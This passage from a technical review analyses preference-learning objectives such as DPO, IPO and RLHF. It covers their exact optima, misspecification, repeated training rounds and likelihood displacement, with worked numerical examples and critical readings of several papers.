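With the single label "A beats B", the policies (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.001, 0, 0.999) all satisfy these conditions and have zero loss. The third almost never gives A, the chosen response. An exact optimiser of the DPO loss could return any of them.

That is a strong objection to proofs that treat "the" DPO minimiser as a good policy. It is weaker as a prediction about training, because the set of minimisers also contains good policies and a run may not reach a bad one. In this tabular setting, gradient descent on a single comparison can only raise the chosen response's probability, so the policy would approach (1, 0, 0).

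A second model in the same work is less reassuring. It is a bag-of-words policy, which has one parameter per token and draws tokens independently, without regard to order. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". All four words start with probability 1/4, so each response has probability 1/64, or about 0.016. The responses differ in one word, so every gradient step raises the parameter of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. Once each has moved by 3, the margin is 6, but the probability of "the cat sat" has fallen to 0.002 and that of "cat cat cat" has risen to 0.75.

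Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, training lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability and moves probability to strings that repeat whichever token most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. The chosen response's actual probability can rise at first. In the example, it reaches 0.021 when each parameter has moved by 1.

However, these propositions concern steps of gradient descent, and the same loss has better optima. A policy that gives "dog" zero probability and the other three words 1/3 each also has zero loss. Its probability of "the cat sat" is 1/27, or 0.037, more than twice the starting value. Since the loss allows this better outcome, the collapse into "cat cat cat" results from the path that gradient descent takes. The bag-of-words example therefore supports the third view, that the gradient steps determine the result, at least as much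 as it supports the second.

As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues train a reward model r̂ and fit the policy to its reward differences, using the loss

E[(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) − β m_θ)²],

where m_θ is now the margin of y₁ over y₂. They prove that if the pairs cover every prompt and response and r̂ is finite, the minimiser over all policies is exactly the KL-optimal policy for r̂. The theorem confirms that full coverage and finite targets are together enough to repair the objective, though full coverage is as unattainable here as it is for DPO.

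Their experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and a dataset of summaries relabelled with a reward model that served as the ground truth. They selected 30,000 training pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less. A version of DPO with an added penalty, which gives it a finite optimum under simplifying assumptions, did not improve on distillation. Removing the infinite margins is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit of distillation.

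On ordinary helpfulness data the differences were small. DPO beat its starting model in 64.2% of comparisons, and distillation from several reward models did so in 65.8%. A policy that had put nearly all its probability on text outside the data could hardly have won that often. The runs lasted 10,000 steps, and Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose β and the model, so the results are weak evidence of where DPO would end up if it ran to convergence.

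### A network that cannot represent the reward

In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case in which DPO training lowers the expected reward even with complete coverage, unlimited data and exact minimisation.

The prompt has three responses, which can be called good, fair and poor, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ:

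π(fair) = e^θ/S, π(good) = e^(−θ)/S, π(poor) = 1/S, with S = 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ).

The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability 1/3. Any change that makes the fair response more likely makes the good one less likely. The implicit rewards of fair, good and poor are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. No value of θ makes these equal to 1, 2 and 0, which is what *misspecified* means here.

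Now suppose that comparisons of fair with poor vastly outnumber all others. Judges prefer fair to poor 73% of the time, and the loss on this pair is lowest when βθ = 1. DPO therefore sets θ to about 1/β. It has learned correctly that fair beats poor, but the good response has lost probability as a side effect. The following table gives the results for β = 10:

| Policy | Good, fair, poor | Expected reward | Objective J |
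|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact DPO, mostly fair against poor | 0.301, 0.367, 0.332 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Exact DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.348, 0.319, 0.333 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Best policy of this form | 0.351, 0.316, 0.333 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model would return the policy in the last row, since its second stage maximises J directly over the available policies. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO instead finds the implicit reward whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. If the network can express the true reward as an implicit reward, both methods return the same policy. Otherwise, the policy DPO returns depends on the weights. In the lopsided case, J(π_best) − J(π_n) stays at about 0.074 even when n is infinite, so more data cannot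 make DPO return the best policy that the network can represent.

In the third row, which has equal numbers of each pair, as a uniform reference policy would generate, exact DPO obtains nearly all of the possible improvement. If good–fair and good–poor comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when fair–poor comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as either. The example therefore shows a failure only when the policy is restricted and the comparisons are badly unbalanced.

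A language model is also restricted in the formal sense, because its possible responses vastly outnumber its billions of parameters. Nobody has shown how far its best implicit reward is from the true one. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence with AuxDPO, a variant of DPO that adds two adjustable variables per training pair, meant to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain over DPO is large, but the added variables change the gradients as well as the optimum, so the result cannot show that misspecification caused DPO's weakness.

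### Where exact RLHF and exact DPO agree

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, turn this kind of example into a general comparison. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation at every stage, and ask which method achieves the higher J. The answer depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent π*:

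| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent π*** | Both methods return π* | DPO returns π*; RLHF may do worse |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF returns the best available policy; DPO may do worse | Either may win |

In the lower right cell, the two methods tie if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same functions, and online DPO can then sometimes beat both. When only the policy is restricted, online DPO doesn't always help. Shi, Song and colleagues give an example in which it does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a mixed sampler of the kind that speeds up convergence in tabular models.

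They argue that the lower left cell is more likely than the upper right for networks of similar size. A reward model only has to grade a finished response. A policy must choose each token, and the best choice depends on what can follow. For every token before the last, the quantity that the policy has to learn is

q*(token) = β log E[exp(q*(next token)/β)],

where the average is over the reference policy's continuations. A simple reward can therefore produce a complicated q*. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, they prove that a reward model can have a squared error of order k log(d)/n after n comparisons. For DPO the error is at least of order d/n once n is large enough. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, these expressions are 69/n and 1,000/n. The reward model's advantage depends on an estimator that looks for sparse solutions, which ordinary reward training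 does not do explicitly.

To test the comparison, Shi, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and used another model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was weakened, but worse when the reward model was weakened and the policy was not. Both results match the theory. But freezing layers also changes how gradient descent behaves, and none of the runs was an exact optimisation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the network's limits from those of the optimiser's.

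Together, these results contradict the blanket claim that RLHF and DPO are equivalent. They do not show that the DPO objective is always worse, since an inaccurate reward model can make RLHF do worse than DPO.

### Exact optima in repeated rounds

Developers often run preference training in several rounds, where the latest policy generates new responses and sometimes serves as the new reference. Chen and colleagues study what happens if every round returns the exact IPO optimum. They introduce two settings between 0 and 1, where α controls how far the reference follows the current policy and λ is the share of comparison responses that come from that policy.

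In the three-response example with β = 1 and evenly sampled pairs, A has a probability of 0.558 after the first round. If the reference stays fixed, further rounds give the same probability. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, A's odds grow by a factor of 1.26 each round, and its probability reaches 0.91 after ten rounds and 0.99 after twenty. Each round applies the full penalty to movement away from its own reference, but not to the distance covered in earlier rounds. With fixed sampling, t exact rounds are equivalent to a single round with the penalty reduced to β/t.

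Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences follow a consistent and strict order, full replacement of the reference (α = 1) eventually puts all the probability on the top response. With α below 1 the policy keeps some variety, but less of it as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, repeated exact optima may never settle. Suppose each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and both the original reference and the fixed part of the sampling are uniform. The even policy is then unstable whenever

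α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

When the win rate is 70% (a = 0.2), the reference is fixed, sampling is fully on-policy and β = 0.1, the left side is 1.33 and the policy oscillates. Increasing β or using a larger share of older responses restores convergence.

They checked these predictions on 4,924 ordered and 118 cyclic sets of preferences among four responses, built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Higher α and lower β produced larger oscillations in the cyclic sets and less variety in the ordered ones. They calculated the updates from the formula rather than training a language model. They also chose the rating criterion for each pair at random, which can itself create cycles. The results are good evidence about the mathematics of repeated optima, but only suggestive about real pipelines. Chen and colleagues report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO.

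### A disputed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a more sweeping claim. They argue that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption: the KL-optimal policy must give each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair,

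log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. In that case, π* can favour it too.

A two-response case is enough to test the theorem. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The left side of the condition is −2.20 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The KL-optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.232 and still favours B. If DPO is trained on labels with Bradley-Terry frequencies, A wins 73.1% of the time. The loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which puts A's odds at e/9 and its probability at 0.232. Exact DPO and exact RLHF therefore return the same policy even though the condition is false.

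The substitution in DPO's derivation is an algebraic identity, so it holds whichever response π* favours. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix, but say the assumption is still needed for the objectives to be equivalent. In support, they argue that π* is not optimal for DPO because raising the margin slightly above its value at π* lowers the loss. However, their calculation includes only labels in which the preferred response wins. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.263. But B wins 26.9% of the comparisons, and the loss on these rises from 1.313 to 1.463. The average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586, as it must if π* is the minimiser.

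The inequality in this step also does not use the condition on the reference policy. If the inequality were valid, it would show that π* is never optimal for DPO, even in cases where π* is optimal according to the other half of the theorem. That half relies on π* being a stationary point of the loss, which requires the label frequencies to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The two halves of the proof therefore make incompatible assumptions about the data.

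The equivalence also fails when the condition holds if the labels are one-sided. If the reference gives A and B equal probability and every label favours A, the condition holds, but DPO pushes A's probability to 1, while π* gives it 0.731. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. This is again Azar and colleagues' objection, and it applies to any reference policy.

Yang and colleagues also tested a modified loss that demands a larger margin. Starting from three deliberately misaligned reference models, DPO achieved length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, and the modified loss 24% to 28%. A larger margin may well be useful when the reference is poor, but the comparison does not test whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

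They are correct that π* can favour a dispreferred response. This follows from the penalty in J, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces the same preference. In the two-response case, π* favours A when β is below 0.455, whichever of the two methods developers use to reach π*.

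## The view that gradient steps decide the result

The first two views both concern the minimum of an objective. On the third view, the minimum explains little about a trained model, because each gradient step changes the probabilities of many responses at once and these side effects accumulate to produce the final policy. In Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model, for example, gradient descent moved towards "cat cat cat" although the same loss had better minimisers.

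The most studied side effect is *likelihood displacement*, in which the chosen response becomes less probable during DPO even as the loss falls. The arithmetic of a single gradient step shows how this can happen.

### What one step does to each response

Let s_w and s_l be the scores (log-probability gradients) of the chosen and rejected responses. A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by

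Δθ = ηc(s_w − s_l), with c = βσ(−βm_θ),

where η is the learning rate. When the step is small, a response's log-probability changes by approximately the inner product of its score with Δθ. Therefore

Δ log π(y_w) ≈ ηc(‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩),

Δ log π(y_l) ≈ ηc(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²).

Here ‖s‖ is the length of the vector s, and the inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, ηc‖s_w − s_l‖², which is never negative. To first order, then, every step widens the margin, which is the only quantity the DPO loss depends on.

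Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.6, so the inner product is 1.2. In units of ηc, the chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The margin grows by 2.6 and the loss falls, but the chosen response becomes less likely.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Their condition for avoiding its bad effects is that the inner product must not exceed either squared length. There are three possible outcomes:

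| Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Example with cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls | Lengths 1 and 1: +0.4, −0.4 |
| Above ‖s_w‖² only | Falls | Falls faster | Lengths 1 and 2: −0.2, −2.8 |
| Above ‖s_l‖² only | Rises faster | Rises | Lengths 2 and 1: +2.8, +0.2 |

The inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so it cannot exceed both squared lengths. Similar responses therefore cause displacement only if their scores also differ in length. The chosen response loses probability when the cosine exceeds ‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖, which is 0.5 in the worked case.

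Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's log-probability had a larger gradient norm than the chosen response's. This fits a property of language models' output layers, where less probable tokens tend to have larger log-probability gradients. Displacement may therefore reinforce itself, because the rejected response's gradient grows as its probability falls, and later steps then lower the chosen response's probability more strongly.

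### Why separate parameters hide the effect

In a tabular policy, each response has its own parameter, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The score of a response is then a vector with a 1 in that response's position, minus the vector of all the probabilities. These probabilities cancel in s_w − s_l, so a DPO step raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount and leaves the others alone. If p_w and p_l are the current probabilities of the two responses and S is the sum of all squared probabilities, then

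‖s_w‖² = 1 − 2p_w + S and ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ = S − p_w − p_l.

The difference is 1 − p_w + p_l, which is positive whenever both responses have nonzero probability. In the three-response example, A has probability 0.5 and B has 0.3, so training on the label "A beats B" raises A's log-probability at a rate of 0.8 and lowers B's at a rate of 1.2. A's probability increases even if the step is large.

Displacement from a single pair therefore requires shared parameters. It cannot occur in tabular theory, including Shi and colleagues' proofs of fast convergence, because that theory assumes responses share no parameters. Yuan and colleagues prove a special case of the result for a language model that gives one-token answers and in which only the last layer is trained. In that model the chosen token always gains probability, because the chosen and rejected tokens depend on the same internal features and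 differ only in their output weights.

### Pairs that share most of their words

The situation changes when responses have several tokens. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in one word in the middle. Before that word, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel. At the differing word, the chosen token gains 1 − p_w + p_l. (Their formula reverses the signs of p_w and p_l, but both versions are positive.) After that word, both responses have the same tokens, so DPO pushes their probabilities both up and down.

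For this last part, their formula in effect gives both responses the same adjustable logits at each position. They also assume that each shared token is more probable after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Suppose the next token has probability 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one, and only one other token is possible. The upward push on its logit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the downward push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The downward push is stronger, so the token's log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.02. Fifty such tokens would cancel a gain of 1 at the differing word. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, four tokens would be enough. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on how much the differing word changes the predictions that follow.

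They tested this by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. Each answer was "Positive" or "Negative", either alone or followed by a short or long phrase that was the same for both labels. Training made the chosen answer more likely only when the label stood alone. With a phrase added, its log-probability fell, and it fell more with the long phrase than with the short one, as the theorem predicts. At the token level, the scores of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while some tokens shared by both answers had scores with a cosine close to 1.

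However, the gradient condition did not predict the falls in this experiment. With both the short and the long phrase, the measured scores met the condition for the chosen answer to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. The condition also covers only a plain gradient step on one pair, whereas training usually averages over several pairs and often uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter.

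The broader pattern is more convincing. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were trained with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with preference labels, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall together. The chosen response's log-probability rose under four losses that add a term favouring it.

### Interference between pairs

A response's probability can also change because of pairs in which it does not appear. In a batch, the first-order change in the log-probability of any response y is

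η × average over pairs of c⟨s_y, s_w − s_l⟩,

so each pair affects y whenever their scores overlap.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a simpler rule. Let P(y) be the true probability that a response y wins, averaged over the responses it is compared with, and let P_θ(y) be the same average according to the model's implicit reward. By their theorem, one gradient step raises the probability of y if P(y) > P_θ(y), lowers it if P(y) < P_θ(y), and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. The size of the change is proportional to the gap, to how often y appears and to the square of y's own gradient. At the start of training the implicit reward is zero, so P_θ is one half, and a response that wins 73% of its comparisons should gain probability.

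The rule gives an intuitive account of what DPO corrects, but its formula omits the inner products between different responses, so it is reliable only if these are small. They matter even if each response has its own logit, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0.55 and 0, and judges compare all pairs equally often. B truly wins 51.2% of its comparisons, and the untrained model implies 50%. B loses probability on the first step because A's logit rises much more than B's, although according to the theorem B should gain.

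Kim and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the cross terms can matter in a language model. They used 64 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The chosen response therefore has an observed win rate of 1, which always exceeds the model's estimate, so by the theorem every chosen response should gain probability. A gradient step on a single pair did make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It also raised the probability of a paraphrase of the chosen response and hardly changed that of an unrelated response. But when one step used all the pairs together, many chosen responses lost probability.

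Kim and colleagues attribute the falls to semantic correlations between responses. This is plausible because both tests used the same pairs and starting model. But their batch update sums the gradients instead of averaging them, which also makes the step much larger. Some of the falls may therefore come from second-order effects rather than interference between pairs.

### Two weights for every loss

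In their 2024 work, Yuan and colleagues extended the derivation from DPO to a broad family of preference losses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, develop this into an *incentive-score decomposition*. For any loss that depends on a pair only through its two log-probabilities, the downhill direction is

d_w s_w − d_l s_l.

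The model and the data determine the scores, and the loss determines the weights d_w and d_l. Here u_w and u_l are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference, and the margin m is u_w − u_l. For several losses, the table gives the ratio d_w/d_l after the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by one unit and the chosen response's has stayed the same.

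| Loss | Chosen weight d_w | Rejected weight d_l | Ratio at u_w = 0, u_l = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βm) | βσ(−βm) | 1 |
| IPO | 2(1/(2β) − m) | 2(1/(2β) − m) | 1 |
| SimPO | βg/n_w | βg/n_l | n_l/n_w |
| CPO | βh + λ | βh | Above 1 |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−u_w) | σ(u_l) | 1.86 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | exp(u_l) | 2.72 |
| DDRO | 1 | exp(u_l)/(2 − exp(u_l)) | 4.44 |
| DIL-LSIF | exp(u_w) | exp(2u_l) | 7.39 |

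SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, n_w or n_l. CPO adds an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen response, with weight λ. The sigmoid factors g and h shrink as each method's version of the margin grows. DDRO and the three DIL losses come from methods for estimating density ratios and have separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses.

When the scores have a positive cosine ρ, a step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one if

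ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖).

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Both responses lose probability when the ratio is below the band, and both gain when it is above. The band narrows as ρ approaches 1. In the worked case, with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, it runs from 1.2 to 3.33. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is just below the band in this case. If the scores stayed the same, the ratios in the table would put DIL-BCE and DIL-UKL inside the band, while DDRO and DIL-LSIF would raise the probability of both responses.

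At the start of training, when u_w and u_l are both zero, DDRO and the DIL losses also have a ratio of 1, so on any single pair they move in the same direction as DPO. This is consistent with Chen, Wu and colleagues' observation that a run may reach the desired behaviour only after a transition period. They also found that a loss with separate terms can still fail. On Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, DDRO could leave the band, while CPO sometimes overshot it and raised the likelihood of both responses.

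### Changing the gradients but not the loss

If the path matters, changing the gradient steps while keeping the same loss should change the trained model. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested this with a method called *reward calibration*, which makes the ratio of the weights equal to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. This amounts to scaling both scores to the same length. Yuan and colleagues had earlier suggested an algorithm that uses the same ratio.

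The method works as follows. Before computing the loss, the program replaces the chosen log-probability z by

a·z + (1 − a)·(a copy of z that the gradient calculation treats as a constant).

This sum still equals z, so the forward pass and the value of the loss stay the same. The backward pass, however, multiplies the gradient through the chosen response by a and the gradient through the rejected response by 1/a, where a² is the desired ratio divided by the current one. In the worked case, a is √2. The chosen log-probability then rises by 0.57 instead of falling by 0.2, and the rejected one falls by 1.13 instead of 2.8. The margin still grows, but by 1.70 instead of 2.6.

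With ideal data, this modification doesn't change DPO's optimum. Suppose judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and label each pair many times. At π*, the total gradients from the labels "A beats B" and "B beats A" cancel. They still cancel under reward calibration, because it gives the two labels reciprocal scaling factors. With unanimous labels, DPO has no finite minimiser, and the modified steps can lead to a different policy.

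The practical version approximates score lengths by measuring them only at the output layer, or only in the last adapter modules when developers train small added modules instead of the whole network. It also smooths the ratios with a running average over steps. A smoothed factor applies nearly the same scaling to both labels of a pair, so the pulls need not cancel at π*. Reward calibration can therefore change the end point of training as well as the path, even though the loss function is the same.

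Chen, Wu and colleagues trained four models of between 410 million and about 7 billion parameters for one pass through the preference data. With calibration, runs entered and stayed in the band more often. The following scores are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Loss | Mistral-7B, without | Mistral-7B, with | Qwen2.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
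| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | 36.23 | 36.38 | 45.12 | 45.35 |

The two large gains should be treated with caution. Without calibration, the Mistral models trained with DPO and DDRO scored exactly the same on three of the tests, including 22.70 on the multiple-choice science test ARC, about what guessing would give. Yet the DPO model solved 37.60% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, about as many as the calibrated models. A completely broken model could hardly do this, so a fault in the evaluation may explain part of the gap. On a different preference dataset, DPO scored 30.14 on MMLU-Pro without calibration and 30.17 with it.

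Most of the other differences are smaller than the standard errors on individual tests. These benchmarks are also weak measures of whether a model gives the answers people prefer. AlpacaEval 2 is more relevant to that question. With the language model DeepSeek V3.2 as judge, calibration brought DPO's win rate on Pythia-2.8B to 70.56%, compared with 51.43% for calibrated DIL-BCE, which had less displacement to correct. The experiments are good evidence that the gradient steps, and not just the loss value, determine what happens to the chosen response, but weaker evidence that preventing displacement makes a model better.

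### Trading margin for probability

A simpler remedy reduces the weight on the rejected response directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −E[log σ(βu_w − fβu_l)].

The ratio of the weights becomes 1/f. In the worked case with f = 0.8, the chosen log-probability rises by 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, the rejected one falls by 2.0, and the margin grows by 2.04 instead of 2.6. With f = 0.95, the chosen log-probability would still fall by 0.14.

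Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds more generally. Compared with a DPO step from the same parameters, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨s_w, s_l⟩, and changes a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²). The comparison is cleanest at the start of training, when the sigmoid factors of the two losses are equal.

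The DPO-Shift paper measured both terms with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with several model answers to each prompt. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so DPO-Shift would usually help the chosen response. The second term was negative for 81.7%, so DPO-Shift would usually reduce the margin. For most of the remaining 18.3%, an ordinary DPO step on the pair alone would make the rejected response more likely.

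Changing f, the weight on the rejected response, by 5% in either direction had a large effect. After DPO-Shift training with f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.475, compared with 18.996 after DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each token, so the model trained with DPO-Shift predicted the chosen responses much better. With f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

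The effect on answer quality is less clear. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the answers, Llama 3 8B scored 6.513 after DPO and 6.738 with the best DPO-Shift setting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried sixteen settings, but only seven beat DPO on this model and only three did on Qwen 2 7B. With a factor of 0.95, Llama scored 6.444, below DPO, despite the large improvement in perplexity. A higher probability for the chosen response is therefore not a reliable sign of better answers.

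DPO-Shift also changes the loss, and therefore the set of exact minimisers. Its results confirm the calculations for individual gradient steps, but unlike reward calibration, it does not test whether following a different training path on the same loss would produce a different model.

### Adjusting β during training

The sigmoid factor in the DPO gradient also shapes the path, because it shrinks as the margin grows. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, try to hold this factor near a target level by changing β after each step:

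β_new = β·exp(−κ(βm − z*)),

where m is the batch's average margin, z* is the desired value of βm, and κ controls how fast β changes. If the margin grows so that βm exceeds the target, β falls. For a constant margin, the rule settles at β = z*/m, provided that κz* is less than 2 and β starts close enough to that value.

After training on UltraFeedback with β adjusted using feedback, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2% after ordinary DPO. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 22.1% and 17.2%. Three schedules that changed β without feedback gave Llama win rates between 19.1% and 20.3%, so the timing of changes in β seems to matter, as the third view predicts.

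But β also sets the strength of the KL penalty, so each time the rule changes β, it changes the target π*. The gains could come from a better optimization path or from a better final β. Training with β fixed at its final value from the start would help separate these explanations.

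## Where the lost probability goes in DPO

The probabilities a model assigns to all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. When DPO makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, other responses must become more likely, and the harm depends on which ones.

Researchers disagree about what causes displacement. Some attribute it to the data and the loss, because labels contradict each other, the two responses in a pair barely differ, and one-sided labels push the margin towards infinity. If they are right, cleaner data or a loss with a finite optimum should remove displacement. Others attribute it to the directions in which the network represents words and contexts, in which case a single clean comparison can cause it.

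### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested DPO on single comparisons. They measured likelihood displacement by the fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They called it *benign* if the responses that gained probability were as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they were much worse.

The experiment excluded most of the causes that earlier work had proposed for displacement: limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, multi-token responses and the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different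 prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants; a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; variants of "No" |
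| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; variants of "Sure" |

The size of the fall in probability is a poor measure of the harm. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because Llama moved probability from "Yes" to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which the model treats as different tokens. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

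An extreme optimum could still explain the displacement in these runs, because DPO has no finite minimiser when given a single uncontradicted label. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with IPO, whose target margin is finite, and found similar results. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the supervised fine-tuning. It therefore does not require an infinite target, conflicting pairs or earlier fine-tuning.

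### Directions in the output layer

To explain these results, Razin and colleagues studied the last step of a language model's computation. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, the *hidden embedding*. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list W_z, its *unembedding*. The inner product of W_z and h is the token's logit.

Suppose that training changes only h. A DPO step then moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. The log-probability of any token z changes at a rate proportional to

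⟨W_z − W̄, W_w − W_l⟩,

where W̄ is the average unembedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A token gains if its unembedding points further along the direction of the step than the average does.

A case with one trainable coordinate shows how "Yes" can gain probability from a comparison that doesn't include it. Suppose the unembeddings along this coordinate are −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The other coordinates of h stay fixed and give starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, respectively, so the probability-weighted average unembedding is −0.925. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, which is towards "Yes".

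| Token | Unembedding | Rate of change of log-probability | Probability at start | Probability after h has moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | −0.04 | 0.900 | 0.247 |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | −0.29 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Yes | +1 | +0.96 | 0.050 | 0.748 |

Training has increased the margin between "No" and "Never" from 0 to 1, which lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.313 with β = 1. But the model now answers "Yes" three times out of four, because "No" and "Never" lie on the same side of the axis. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they have in common, and the small remainder points in the opposite direction.

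In a real model, unembeddings have thousands of coordinates and are known to encode meaning partly as directions. Razin and colleagues prove that the tokens best aligned with W_w − W_l gain the most probability. They found that a large part of this difference was often perpendicular to the chosen token's own unembedding. A step along this difference can therefore favour tokens unrelated or opposite in meaning to the chosen one.

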